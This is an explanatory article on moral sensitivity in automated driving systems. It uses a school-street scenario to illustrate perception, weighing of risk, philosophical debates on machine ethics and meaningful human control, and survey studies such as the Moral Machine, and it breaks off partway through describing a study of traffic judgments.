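# Moral sensitivity in the design and evaluation of autonomous vehicles

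## What moral sensitivity means for a driving system

Moral sensitivity in a driving system is the capacity to detect the features of a situation that affect someone's risk or welfare, weigh them appropriately, and adjust the vehicle's behaviour in response. The term comes from moral philosophy, where it describes people. Writers in machine ethics, the study of how to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, apply it to machines. Philosophers dispute whether a driving system needs it.

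It is ten past three on a street beside a primary school. Parents wait on the pavement and a few children chase each other near the kerb. A double-parked car blocks half the lane and hides the pavement behind it. A robotaxi (a driverless taxi) approaches at 30 km/h with one passenger. On most afternoons nothing will go wrong, but deployed fleets have had worse outcomes in similar scenes.

### How the vehicle drives down the street

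The robotaxi runs on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver. The ADS repeats a chain of computations many times a second. Perception software turns signals from cameras, radar and usually lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, such as a stationary car 22 metres ahead and a pedestrian 1.2 metres tall walking towards the kerb. Prediction software then gives each moving object several possible futures and a probability for each. The pedestrian stays on the pavement in most of these futures and steps into the road in a few.

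The trajectory planner then chooses the vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds. In a common design, it generates many candidate paths and scores each one by adding up penalties for passing close to people, braking hard, breaking a traffic rule and losing time. It picks the path with the lowest total, and control software turns that path into steering and braking. Some newer systems use one neural network trained to do several of these jobs together. The list of objects may then exist only as a pattern of numbers inside the network, which makes it harder to inspect.

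Sometimes no candidate path is acceptable. For example, a parked car may block the lane when the only way around it crosses a solid line. The vehicle can then send a query to remote assistance staff, who answer it or give guidance but do not steer the vehicle.

Engineers design an automated driving system (ADS) for particular roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, which make up its operational design domain. The Society of Automotive Engineers defines six levels of automation, which *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) presents as background to debates on vehicle ethics. They run from level 0, where the driver does everything, to levels 4 and 5, where the vehicle does. Today's robotaxis are level 4 systems, which drive themselves only inside their domain.

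Choosing where and when a driving system may operate is already a decision about other people's safety. An operator who keeps the fleet away from schools between three and four o'clock protects the children without any vehicle having to detect them. This approach is limited, because a city service that avoided every street with a badly parked car and a child on it could operate on few streets.

### Noticing, weighing, acting

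The definition contains three steps, and each can fail while the other two work.

A driving system notices a feature when some quantity inside the system takes a different value because the feature is present. This does not imply awareness. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, considers the "frames problem" one of the main obstacles to machine ethics, according to a profile in Yale Scientific. The problem is how a system determines that its situation is morally significant, which of its information is relevant, and whether it has enough. In the case of the double-parked car, the system lacks information, and the software has to register that part of its view is blocked, which engineers call an occlusion. If it reports the hidden strip of pavement as empty because no sensor signal came back from it, the planner has no basis for slowing the vehicle. The vehicle may then drive too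 fast past a child it never detected, even if every later computation is correct.

Weighing means that the registered feature shifts the ranking of the options by a suitable amount. A system can have all the information it needs and still fail at this. For example, the software may list the children at the kerb correctly and predict their movements well, but the engineers may have set the penalty for delay so high that the fast, close pass still ranks first.

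To illustrate a failure of acting, suppose the robotaxi stops for the children, but on the school crossing. The software registers that the vehicle is blocking the crossing and ranks moving away above everything else. But the vehicle can only leave by reversing, which needs approval from remote assistance, and that approval takes forty seconds to arrive. In the meantime, the children walk round the bonnet into the oncoming lane.

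A car may pass a child too fast because it did not detect the child, or because it detected the child but gave the child too little weight. A parent watching from the pavement cannot tell which happened. If the system keeps an explicit list of detected objects, the vehicle's logs can show whether the child was on it.

The word "because" in the definition also needs care, since a robotaxi may drive slowly past the school only because the lorry in front is slow. *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (Graff, 2024) makes the general point that a system may have done the right thing so far by luck, because programming with no moral purpose happened to match moral demands. A reliable system would also do the right thing in situations that have not occurred. This suggests comparing the vehicle's speed with and without children present while keeping the street, traffic and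 speed limit the same. If the speed does not change, the children were not the cause. Each feature needs its own test, including the time of day. A vehicle that slows at ten past three whether or not any child is in view is responding to the hour, which may be the better thing to respond to.

Graff's notion of moral sensitivity is more demanding than the one used here. Graff takes it from philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle and defines it as an uncodified practical skill of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant and how they are relevant. "Uncodified" means that no finite set of rules could replace the skill. A definition for testing vehicles has to leave open whether rules could replace it, because otherwise a planner that follows rules would fail without being tested.

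"Suitable" is a moral term, and the definition does not specify who decides what weight is suitable. Graff handles the same gap by assuming shared intuitions about the right choice in a range of cases. On the school street, that assumption seems safe for whether the car should slow down, but less safe for how slowly it should go and how long a passenger should wait.

### Which features bear on risk and welfare

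Risk, for a particular person, is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. For person $i$,

$$R_i = p_i \times s_i$$

Counting risk separately for each person shows who bears it, which a total does not. Swinging wide of the parked car lowers the risk to the children but raises it for a cyclist coming the other way, so the total risk could fall even though the cyclist is worse off.

Some features, such as occlusion and erratic movement, change the probability of a collision. The children playing tag are more likely to enter the road than the parents standing still. Context matters as much as sensor data. Suppose, using invented figures, that a child is hidden behind one in 500 parked cars on an ordinary street, and behind one in 20 outside this school at home time. The sensor data could be identical in both places, showing only a parked car, but a hidden child is 25 times more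 likely at the school.

Other features change how bad a collision would be. An impact that would dent a car door can kill a vulnerable road user, meaning a person without a vehicle's protection, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Mass matters because a heavy vehicle does more damage to a light vehicle or a person than they do to it. Age matters because old people's bones break more easily and small children are hit higher on the body.

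Speed belongs on both sides of the multiplication, as a short calculation shows. A vehicle that starts braking after a delay $t$ and then slows at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop from speed $v$. Take a delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², which a dry road allows. From 30 km/h the vehicle stops in about 9 metres; from 50 km/h it needs about 21. If a child steps out from behind the parked car 12 metres ahead, the slower vehicle stops some 3 metres short and the faster one hits the child at about 40 km/h. Nothing that the faster vehicle's software does once the child is visible can make up for the speed it chose earlier.

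A third group of features concerns what people may claim from each other. A child on the crossing has right of way, and the vehicle owes the child a stop even if it could pass without touching anyone. Consent to risk also affects these claims. The passenger chose to get into a driverless taxi and the people on the pavement did not, which is some reason not to shift danger from the passenger to them. These features often carry information about probability as well, since people with right of way tend to step out believing that traffic will stop.

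Moral sensitivity also includes noticing signs of need. If a grandfather has fallen on the pavement near the school gate and cannot get up, but is nowhere near the vehicle's path, his collision risk is close to zero. A planner that computes only $p \times s$ will treat him as a stationary object, which is correct by its own standard. An ambulance with its siren on, or a person stranded in a live lane, also signals a need for help or room. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, asked whether a good general-purpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid when this delays its owner's tasks, and whether the owner should be able to choose the setting. They left both questions open, and refining the collision-risk calculation will not answer them for cars.

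Social status differs from all of these. An expensive coat doesn't affect where its wearer will walk or how badly a collision would injure them, and it doesn't give them a stronger claim to the road. Using social status to decide whom to endanger is at best disputed, and some official codes forbid using personal characteristics this way.

Age is the awkward case because a driving system can use it in two ways. It is evidence about how a person will move and how badly an impact would hurt them, and a planner that ignored it would endanger children. It can also serve as a reason to prefer one life to another when someone will be hit whatever happens. Allen and colleagues pose that problem with a driverless train that can run into either five railway workers or one child, and ask whether anyone would want the system to use the information. A person can accept the first use of age and reject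 the second. Much of the public argument has been about choosing between lives, and *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* argues that researchers are mistaken to treat such dilemmas as benchmarks of whether an algorithm acts ethically. In the school street example, no one has to be hit, and the useful question is how fast to drive past the parked car.

### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen arrange machines along two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Yale Scientific explains autonomy as what the technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity as which inputs it can use in its decisions. A hammer has neither. A machine can also have much more of one than the other. An aircraft's autopilot has plenty of autonomy and little ethical sensitivity, while a program for teaching medical ethics may process many moral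 considerations but control nothing.

Defining sensitivity by inputs is rather loose, since a camera image contains thousands of facts that the software never uses. The three steps above are stricter because an input counts only if it changes what the vehicle does.

As machines gain autonomy and sensitivity, they pass through stages. At the stage of operational morality, the moral significance of what a machine does lies entirely with the people who design and use it. The designers can foresee the situations it will meet and program a response to each. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, an article on machine morality, presents this as an extension of ordinary safety engineering. According to the article, once a system's autonomy and sensitivity outgrow the designers' ability to fix every course of action beforehand, the machine itself needs a capacity to assess moral challenges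 and respond to them. Wallach and Allen call that capacity functional morality.

Full moral agency requires much more than this. Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, list a sense of self, an understanding that others have minds, a grasp of meaning and at least functional consciousness among its probable prerequisites. A driving system can be functionally moral without them. Wallach (2010), reading from the book, compared such machines to chess programs, which win tournaments without getting the credit. Responsibility for a crash would then stay with people and companies, however well the software responded to the children.

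A thermostat ranks near the bottom on both dimensions. It senses only temperature and can only switch a furnace on or off. A cold room can kill a frail person, but the thermostat responds the same way when the room is empty. Any moral content in its behaviour comes from whoever set the dial. Graff places automatic thermostats at the point where a system is too specialised to count as functionally moral.

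Automatic emergency braking shows more moral sensitivity. A simple version divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and brakes when that time drops below a threshold. At 30 km/h, a child 12 metres ahead is 1.4 seconds away. The system detects something of great moral importance and acts on it, but this is operational morality because the system can only brake, and its engineers fixed in advance when it does so. It also doesn't respond to the hidden strip of pavement until somebody walks out of it.

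The robotaxi has far more autonomy. It sets its own speed, decides whether to wait behind the parked car or go around it, and chooses where to let the passenger out among the children. No engineer can list every arrangement of people and vehicles it will meet. By the criterion in *From Asimov's laws*, it needs functional morality. It may not have any, though, because a robotaxi could have wide powers but, like an autopilot, very few of the relevant responses.

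One proposal for judging whether a driving system has moral sensitivity is to look for a particular kind of agency. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) say that a machine meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate that expectation. An explicitly ethical machine can evaluate actions for itself, and may break a rule when doing so serves the rule's purpose. Their example is a vehicle that breaks a traffic rule to greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident. On the school street, that could mean crossing the solid line to leave more room beside the children.

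They also want an outside observer to be able to tell the difference, because the internal logic of such systems is too opaque to read. The observer needs a theory of what counts as ethical that predicts the machine's behaviour better than any rival theory, but must be unable to guarantee that the machine will comply. The second condition suits driving badly, because a developer who could prove that a vehicle always slows beside an occlusion would have improved it, yet the vehicle would no longer count as an explicit ethical agent. A fully predictable vehicle can still have moral sensitivity in the three-step sense.

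Another of their arguments applies better to vehicles. Where nobody can list every permitted action, they say, verification has to show that the machine always takes certain considerations into account. For a vehicle, that means checking its response to each relevant feature separately, and some responses must be faster than others. Wallach and colleagues observe that moral behaviour can be reflexive or deliberate. The vehicle has to brake for a child in the road as quickly as a reflex, but the planner has a few seconds to choose a speed beside the parked car, and a question about the fallen grandfather could wait for a person in remote assistance. A robotaxi may do the first two well and still drive past the grandfather, so a single score for its ethical sensitivity would be misleading.

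## Philosophical arguments on whether moral sensitivity is required

A robotaxi has some moral sensitivity if it slows for children outside a school and would not have slowed without them. Whether a safe vehicle needs any moral sensitivity is a separate question. The simplest argument that it does starts from the avoidance of harm.

### The argument from harm avoidance

1. A vehicle that reliably avoids harming people must behave differently where the prospect of harm differs.
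2. The prospect of harm depends on features of the situation, such as a blocked view or a child at the kerb.
3. So a vehicle that reliably avoids harming people must behave differently according to those features.

The school street has already illustrated premise 2. "Reliably" is there to exclude a vehicle that has hit nobody so far only by luck.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 1, which claims that a vehicle *must* slow down where the danger is greater. This sounds obvious because careful human drivers do so, but a single safe vehicle that treated all situations alike would refute it.

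### A vehicle that creeps past everything

A hypothetical vehicle drives everywhere at 5 km/h and uses a single front sensor to stop for anything in its path, whether a toddler or a carrier bag. With the same delay and braking as the robotaxi, it stops in about 0.8 metres. It does not adjust for schools, parked cars or the time of day, yet it would almost never hurt anybody on the school street.

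The vehicle does respond to one feature, whether something is in its way, and without the sensor it would roll over a person lying in the road. But it does not distinguish people from rubbish or children from adults, and it does not act in advance. Premise 1 is therefore false as it stands, because a vehicle can avoid harm by treating nearly every situation as the worst case.

The price of this strategy is easy to calculate. Solved for speed, the earlier stopping-distance formula gives the highest speed from which a vehicle with delay $t$ and braking rate $a$ can stop within a clear distance $d$:

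$$v_{\max}(d) = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

The highest acceptably safe speed is about 92 km/h with 60 metres of clear road, 36 km/h with 12 metres, and 6 km/h with one metre. A vehicle that cannot tell these cases apart has to drive at 6 km/h in all of them. More generally, if $v^*(f)$ is the highest acceptably safe speed in situation $f$, a vehicle that ignores the differences between situations can go no faster than the minimum of $v^*(f)$ over every situation it might meet.

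At 5 km/h, an automated vehicle is about as fast as walking. Much milder caution also has drawbacks. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, notes that automated vehicles can seem overly cautious or rigid, which undermines trust and public acceptance.

The creeping vehicle can also do harm without touching anyone. Suppose an ambulance is stuck behind it on a narrow street 800 metres long. The street takes almost ten minutes at walking pace, against less than two at 30 km/h, and the patient may not survive the delay. To make room, the vehicle would have to detect the siren and pull in, which means responding to a feature of the situation. On a motorway, the vehicle would itself be a hazard, because lorries would come up behind it at 80 km/h or more.

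A defender of the creeping vehicle could propose keeping it off motorways and narrow streets, but this works only if somebody sorts the roads by their features. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) makes a related suggestion, that vehicles that cannot safely interact with pedestrians and cyclists should have separate lanes. Platform doors similarly separate driverless metro trains from people on the platform. In these cases, the people who plan the road or railway supply the sensitivity that the vehicle lacks.

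Another way to avoid the need for moral sensitivity is to accept more risk. A vehicle that drove at 30 km/h everywhere, with quick reactions, might injure fewer people per kilometre than human drivers do. If it only had to meet an average standard, it would not need to distinguish the school from any other street. But in the invented figures used earlier, there is a hidden child behind one in 500 ordinary parked cars and one in 20 at the school. If the fleet passes 100 ordinary parked cars for each one at the school, then in 101 passes it encounters, on average, 0.2 hidden children on ordinary streets and 0.05 at the school. Slowing down at that one car in 101 would deal with a fifth of the encounters. An operator whose vehicles didn't slow down there could still beat the average, but would have trouble justifying that choice to the parents.

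The argument therefore needs the further condition that the vehicle be useful as well as safe. On roads where people walk and cycle, such a vehicle must adjust its behaviour to the features that affect harm, unless someone has removed the variation in those features from its surroundings. The faster it is meant to go where speed is safe, the more finely it must distinguish between situations.

### Varying with the features and treating them as reasons

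This conclusion concerns what might be called weak sensitivity, in which the vehicle's behaviour varies with the features, by whatever mechanism. Strong sensitivity requires the system to treat the features as moral reasons. A strongly sensitive vehicle would slow down because a child could get hurt and that matters, whereas a weakly sensitive one slows down because a number in its planner has increased.

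Injuries depend on speeds and distances, so two vehicles that would behave identically in every possible situation would injure the same people, even if one acted on moral reasons and the other on a lookup table. Safety therefore does not require strong sensitivity for its own sake, but it could require it as a means if no system without moral reasons would behave well in enough situations.

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) argues that a truly autonomous machine cannot act unethically, because it acts on coherent reasons. On this account, behaviour counts as action only if it can be explained both physically and by the agent's reasons. A hiccup has only a physical explanation. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and ethical principles are nothing more than conditions for coherence. For example, a policy of lying whenever it is convenient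 would defeat itself if everyone with the same reason followed it, because nobody would believe the lies.

Even if all of this is correct, little follows about robotaxis, which are not autonomous in that sense. Hooker and Kim say that nothing in their essay implies that machines with such autonomy can or should be developed, and that in the meantime the ethical tests apply to the human designer. Coherent reasons also would not improve a vehicle's sensors, so a machine with good reasons for protecting children would still hit a child it had failed to detect.

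Their example of a self-driving ambulance is more useful to an engineer. Its designer wants to save time on non-emergency trips by using the siren, and writes a separate instruction for each pair of places and each hour of the day, such as "from X to Y between nine and ten, use the siren and take route Z". Each instruction applies so rarely that other drivers would never change their behaviour because of it. Each therefore passes the test of whether everyone could follow it, and a reviewer who checked the software one instruction at a time would approve all of them. The designer's actual reason, getting patients there faster, fails the test because drivers would ignore sirens if all ambulances used them to save time.

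### When the proxy and the feature come apart

The ambulance's instructions specify places and hours, but their purpose is to save time. Driving systems contain many innocent mismatches like this. A proxy is a quantity that stands in for a feature because the two usually occur together. The time of day can be a proxy for children leaving school, and a height of 1.2 metres for being a child. The height proxy also picks out an adult in a wheelchair, whose movements the software would then predict wrongly.

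Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to separate photographs of wolves and huskies. It did well on new pictures, but it had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. They also describe a naval defence system in the Falklands War which, by their account, classified a missile fired by Argentine forces as friendly because allies normally used that type.

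To say what went wrong, they borrow the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan switches on a Wimbledon final, sees Federer win and switches off. Rain has in fact stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play resumes and Federer wins again. The fan's belief is true, and he had good grounds for it, but he did not know who had won, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick's tests, applied to the school street, look like this:

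- If children were near the road, the vehicle would slow down.
- If no children were near the road, the vehicle would not slow down.

An autonomous vehicle has to drive slowly when children are present and not slow down when they are absent. It has to do both across a wide range of circumstances, including many that have never occurred. Avoiding harm depends mainly on the first condition, and useful transport depends on the second. A vehicle that always creeps meets the first condition in all these circumstances but never meets the second, so it gives up useful transport.

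Nozick's definition treats the two failures alike, but an engineer should prefer a proxy that errs towards slowing down. Suppose a vehicle slows near a school only at set times of day. In the school holidays it slows beside an empty playground, and the passenger loses half a minute. But if a pipe bursts and the school sends everyone home at noon, the vehicle drives past the crowd at full speed.

Replacing the clock with direct detection is not always an improvement. The camera cannot detect a child behind the double-parked car, while the clock still gives some reason to expect one. The clock fails on the day of the burst pipe, when the camera still works. Using both makes sense because they fail on different occasions. A camera image is also a kind of proxy, since the software infers a child from a pattern of pixels and can make the same sort of mistake as the classifier that looked for snow.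 No system has direct access to the feature itself, so the important considerations are how wide a range of circumstances the proxy covers and who corrects it when it stops working.

The best argument for strong sensitivity is that it allows an agent to correct its habits when circumstances change. A crossing attendant who goes out at ten past three every day to keep children from getting hurt will go out at noon if she hears that a broken pipe has closed the school early. She can change her routine because she understands its purpose, whereas a lookup table contains nothing that would let it make the same correction.

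But the correction can be made outside the vehicle. Someone at the operating company who cares about the children can change the schedule, provided the school calls and the update arrives before noon. At an unannounced street party, the vehicle has no such help, so it needs to detect children even in unusual places and clothes. Safety therefore seems to require a vehicle with weak sensitivity across a wide range of circumstances, and people who treat the features as moral reasons and can correct the proxies in time. The arguments so far do not show that the vehicle must have moral reasons of its own.

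### Leaving the moral decisions to law and owners

Some critics of machine ethics would leave moral decisions about driving to legislatures and car owners. They point out that society has already made most of these decisions. It does not let individual drivers judge whether speeding, tailgating or driving drunk is acceptable, so a car need not judge it either. The law leaves some choices open, such as whether to pay more for cleaner fuel, and the critics would leave those to the owner. Software could infer the owner's values from purchases and donations and pass them on to the car. A supervisory program would reset any car that had started to copy speeding drivers. The critics do not see vague rules as much of a problem, and suggest that a car at a yield sign could simply wait until other cars are at least five lengths away.

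There is a good argument against letting cars learn morals from human drivers. A car that learns from millions of drivers learns whatever they commonly do, including bad habits such as tailgating.

An obvious objection to having a vehicle follow its owner's values is that some owners like to speed past schools. The critics answer that owners decide only what society has judged not to be truly harmful, and society has already made speeding illegal. This answer is the weakest point of their position, because a choice within the speed limit can still be harmful. Suppose the limit on a school street is 30 km/h, and an impatient owner prefers to pass a double-parked car at 30 rather than 15. If a child steps out six metres ahead, a vehicle travelling at 15 km/h stops with more than two metres to spare, while one travelling at 30 km/h hits the child at about 24 km/h.

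A legislature can require a speed that suits the conditions, but to obey that law, the driving system must detect the conditions and still work out what speed is suitable beside a parked car. Robotaxis add another difficulty because the companies that own them have an interest in keeping trips short.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because these critics reject moral reasoning in the car, not weak sensitivity. A car that waits at a yield sign for a gap of five lengths is weakly sensitive, since it measures something that affects the risk and acts on it.

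### Whether rules can capture moral judgment

Putting good driving into law or software assumes that someone can write down what good driving is. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, an argument aimed at autonomous weapons, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that nobody can do this for moral judgment. Danaher (2015) sets out their reasoning in *Should we stop killer robots*. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can codify that judgment as an exhaustive list of principles. They conclude that machines cannot exercise moral judgment, because nobody can codify it.

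The claim that morality cannot be fully codified goes back to Aristotle by way of the philosopher John McDowell, who wrote that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". He thought that any code, however subtle, would seem wrong in some cases if followed mechanically. For example, a car should normally leave cyclists a metre and a half, but this rule needs an exception for a narrow lane where the cyclist has stopped and is waving the car past. That exception needs another for when the cyclist is an eight-year-old waving to a friend.

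Danaher finds the claim about codifying morality somewhat plausible but is not certain of it. He is more doubtful that machines depend on codified principles, because a machine-learning system infers its own moral principles from many sample cases without the programmer writing them down. This is a reasonable answer to the argument as stated, and it fits newer driving systems that use one trained network for several jobs better than it fit the systems of 2015. The drawback is that a principle inferred this way is not written down where a reviewer could find it, as was the case with the classifier that looked for snow.

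Danaher reports that Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake: a machine can miss a relevant fact, make the wrong moral judgment, or carry out a sound decision badly, for instance too late. These correspond closely to failures of noticing, weighing and acting. Purves and colleagues concede that machines may make fewer mistakes about facts and execution. Danaher questions how much a machine's lack of moral judgment matters. In Danaher's example, a soldier with sound moral judgment picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine without any judgment does so 5 per cent of the time. Danaher asks why anyone should prefer the soldier.

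The reply from Purves and colleagues depends on the ethics of war, which, they argue, requires combatants to act for the right reasons. It is hard to find a similar requirement for motorists. A pedestrian has no complaint against a driver who stops at the crossing only for fear of a fine. Purves and colleagues were looking for an objection to autonomous weapons that would not count equally against driverless cars. Even for weapons, they allow that a large enough gain in other respects could outweigh the objection.

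If McDowell is right, the practical consequence for cars is in testing, because tests based on a finite list of rules will omit the same relevant features as the rules. A vehicle can pass a separate test for every listed feature and then encounter one that isn't listed. The damage is smaller than it would be for a weapon, because a driving system that does not recognise a situation can usually slow down, which only delays the trip. But slowing down is not always acceptable, since a vehicle that stops on a railway crossing could be hit by a train.

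### Whether moral decisions can belong to a machine

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objects to moral machines. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam ends treatment, his father will die and the organs could save three people. If treatment continues, his father will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam installs an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts, does what it recommends and sleeps well. Sparrow finds this shallow, though nobody thinks it shallow to use an app to work out a mortgage or to leave a noisy car with a good mechanic.

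Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, argues that a moral dilemma differs from a calculation because it belongs to the particular person who faces it. Any competent person can work out a mortgage for the borrower, but nobody else can make Adam's decision for him, and he is the one who will feel remorse if it turns out badly. Even the value of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. Sparrow concludes that because a machine has no life of the relevant kind and cannot feel remorse, engineers can build at best a shallow imitation of ethics.

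If Sparrow is right about ethics, which many philosophers would dispute, this rules out strong sensitivity in vehicles but not weak sensitivity. Sparrow grants that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and can show people more or less respect, and that designers can make machines better at achieving the goals they set. The choice of speed beside the parked car resembles the mechanic's problem more than Adam's, because anyone with the data could calculate the speed once someone has decided how much delay is worth accepting to protect a child.

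Deciding how much delay to accept is a moral choice, which an engineer may make months before the vehicle reaches a school. Sparrow argues that the engineer cannot hand this choice to the software, and that responsibility stays with the system's designers or users. He adds that when the stakes are high enough, this may be a strong reason not to use AI at all. But in a large company, the decision may have emerged from the work of a dozen teams, and no one may think of it as theirs.

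### Tracking human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their account of meaningful human control with this sort of gap in mind. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it expresses the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. The two philosophers adapt a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who knows he ought to help someone in need in the street, but cannot make himself go outside, fails the first requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to a chain of designers, operators and software, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

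The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts about its surroundings, however many layers of software separate those people from its actions. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person accountable. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier time, as with a drunk driver who may be incapable of good judgment at the moment of the crash but was capable of it when ordering the drinks.

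This account falls between weak and strong sensitivity. The vehicle has no moral reasons of its own, but its behaviour must vary with people's reasons as well as with the facts. For driving, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this means always obeying the traffic rules and sometimes following unwritten conventions that protect other road users, but not copying individual drivers' interpretations. Statistical software can qualify if it is reliable enough for the purpose, and somebody has to decide what level of reliability is enough.

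An obvious difficulty is whose reasons count, which the account deliberately leaves open. A late passenger wants to arrive sooner, parents want cars to drive very slowly, and the company wants to complete more trips. Control alone also does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon is under meaningful human control, and the commander is guilty. By the same logic, a company that knowingly set the penalty for delay too high would have its fleet under control even though the cars passed children too fast. Moral sensitivity also requires suitable weights, which tracking somebody's reasons does not guarantee.

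The tracing condition is useful here because it identifies a failure that good intentions do not prevent. In the military version, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it, and the commanders overestimate what it can do. On the road, engineers might know that the system misses children behind vans and assume that the operations staff keep it away from schools. If the operations staff assume that it can drive safely near schools, no one is in a position to stop the car, even though everyone means well.

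In a dissertation, Suryana tries to turn these conditions into something engineers can build and measure. The work begins with interviews in which experts on automated vehicles discussed ambiguous everyday situations, with overtaking a cyclist as a case study. The reasons they gave ranged from broad norms to the details of a manoeuvre, depended on context, and often applied at the same time. Suryana concludes that a designer cannot treat human reasons as fixed values or isolated cost terms in a planner.

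The dissertation then translates such reasons into a form that software can process and adds a supervisory layer beside an ordinary motion planner. The layer evaluates candidate trajectories against the reasons of the people involved and adjusts the vehicle's behaviour. A company could add it to an existing system without replacing the controller. But the layer works with numbers that stand in for reasons, so it also has the problem of proxies. If the software represents a cyclist's reasons by the gap the car leaves, it will miss the concern of a cyclist who is more worried about loose gravel at the edge of the road.

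Suryana also asked whether anyone can tell from outside that a vehicle is under meaningful human control. In qualitative studies, users of partially automated cars described feelings of safety, trust, responsibility and readiness to intervene that related to both conditions, tracking and tracing. Behavioural data from driving-simulator experiments captured some aspects of tracking in particular interactions, but behaviour alone was not enough to infer tracing. How far these results apply to robotaxis is uncertain, because robotaxi passengers cannot take over the driving as the users in these studies could.

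The result about tracing is to be expected from the burst pipe case. Two fleets could drive past the school identically for a year, even if only one had a staff member responsible for its timetable. Their driving data would not differ until the day the children came out at noon.

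## Experiments and surveys on which features people judge relevant

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a vehicle should respond to, nor does the word "suitable" specify how much weight each feature deserves. Researchers have tried to answer both questions by asking people, first about fatal crashes and later about ordinary driving.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. Each session had 13 dilemmas. A dilemma showed two outcomes side by side, and the visitor clicked the one they preferred. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

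The dilemmas varied nine features: whether the car had to swerve, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, how many lives were at stake, and the potential victims' species (human or pet), sex, age, fitness and social status. Because the software combined the features largely at random, the researchers could separate the effect of one from the rest. The effect of age, for example, is the difference

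$$\Delta_{\text{age}} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

averaged over everything else in the pictures.

Visitors' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people crossing legally and people of high social status, such as executives. Countries fell into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, than in the Southern cluster, which includes most of Latin America. The Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards people who crossed illegally.

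The visitors were volunteers, and many were young men with a college education, so even 40 million decisions do not represent the views of the world's population. A more basic limitation is that whoever the car hits in each picture is certain to die. Visitors choose only who that is, and they cannot choose for the car to have driven more slowly. Their answers therefore don't show how long people think a passenger should wait to avoid a small chance of hitting a hidden child.

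Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, add that the choices do not show why people made them. Visitors may have spared children because children are less able to get out of the way, or because they have had fewer years of life, and a designer could accept the first reason while rejecting the second.

### Character, act and outcome in ordinary traffic

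Serious crashes often begin with an ordinary bad decision, such as speeding up at a yellow light. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge such decisions. They used the agent-deed-consequence model, in which people combine their evaluations of the driver's character and intentions (the agent), what the driver does (the deed), and how it turns out (the consequence). On this model, people approve if all three are good and disapprove if all three are bad. Mixed cases are harder, such as when a drug dealer carefully drives a bleeding child to hospital but the child dies.

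Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023), in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, had already argued for using realistic traffic scenarios instead of trolley problems, in which someone dies whatever happens. Pflanzer and colleagues describe their experiment as the first empirical test of the model in driving situations.

One experiment used two short stories, each in eight versions that covered every combination of good or bad agent, deed and consequence. In the first, a caring or abusive parent is late driving a child to school and meets a yellow light. The parent either stops or accelerates, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the second, a man who is kind or resentful towards a stray dog drives his disabled mother's cat to the vet, and either obeys the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign. Each participant read one version of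 each story and rated the moral acceptability of the driver's conduct from 1 to 10.

The 274 participants had at least a master's degree in philosophy, and the researchers recruited them through a mailing list and university departments in the United States and Canada. Philosophers are more likely than other people to hold a definite moral theory, so the researchers could check whether a participant's theory changed their judgment. In NC State's press release *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, Dubljević says the researchers also chose philosophers because they would be the most detail-oriented critics of the method.

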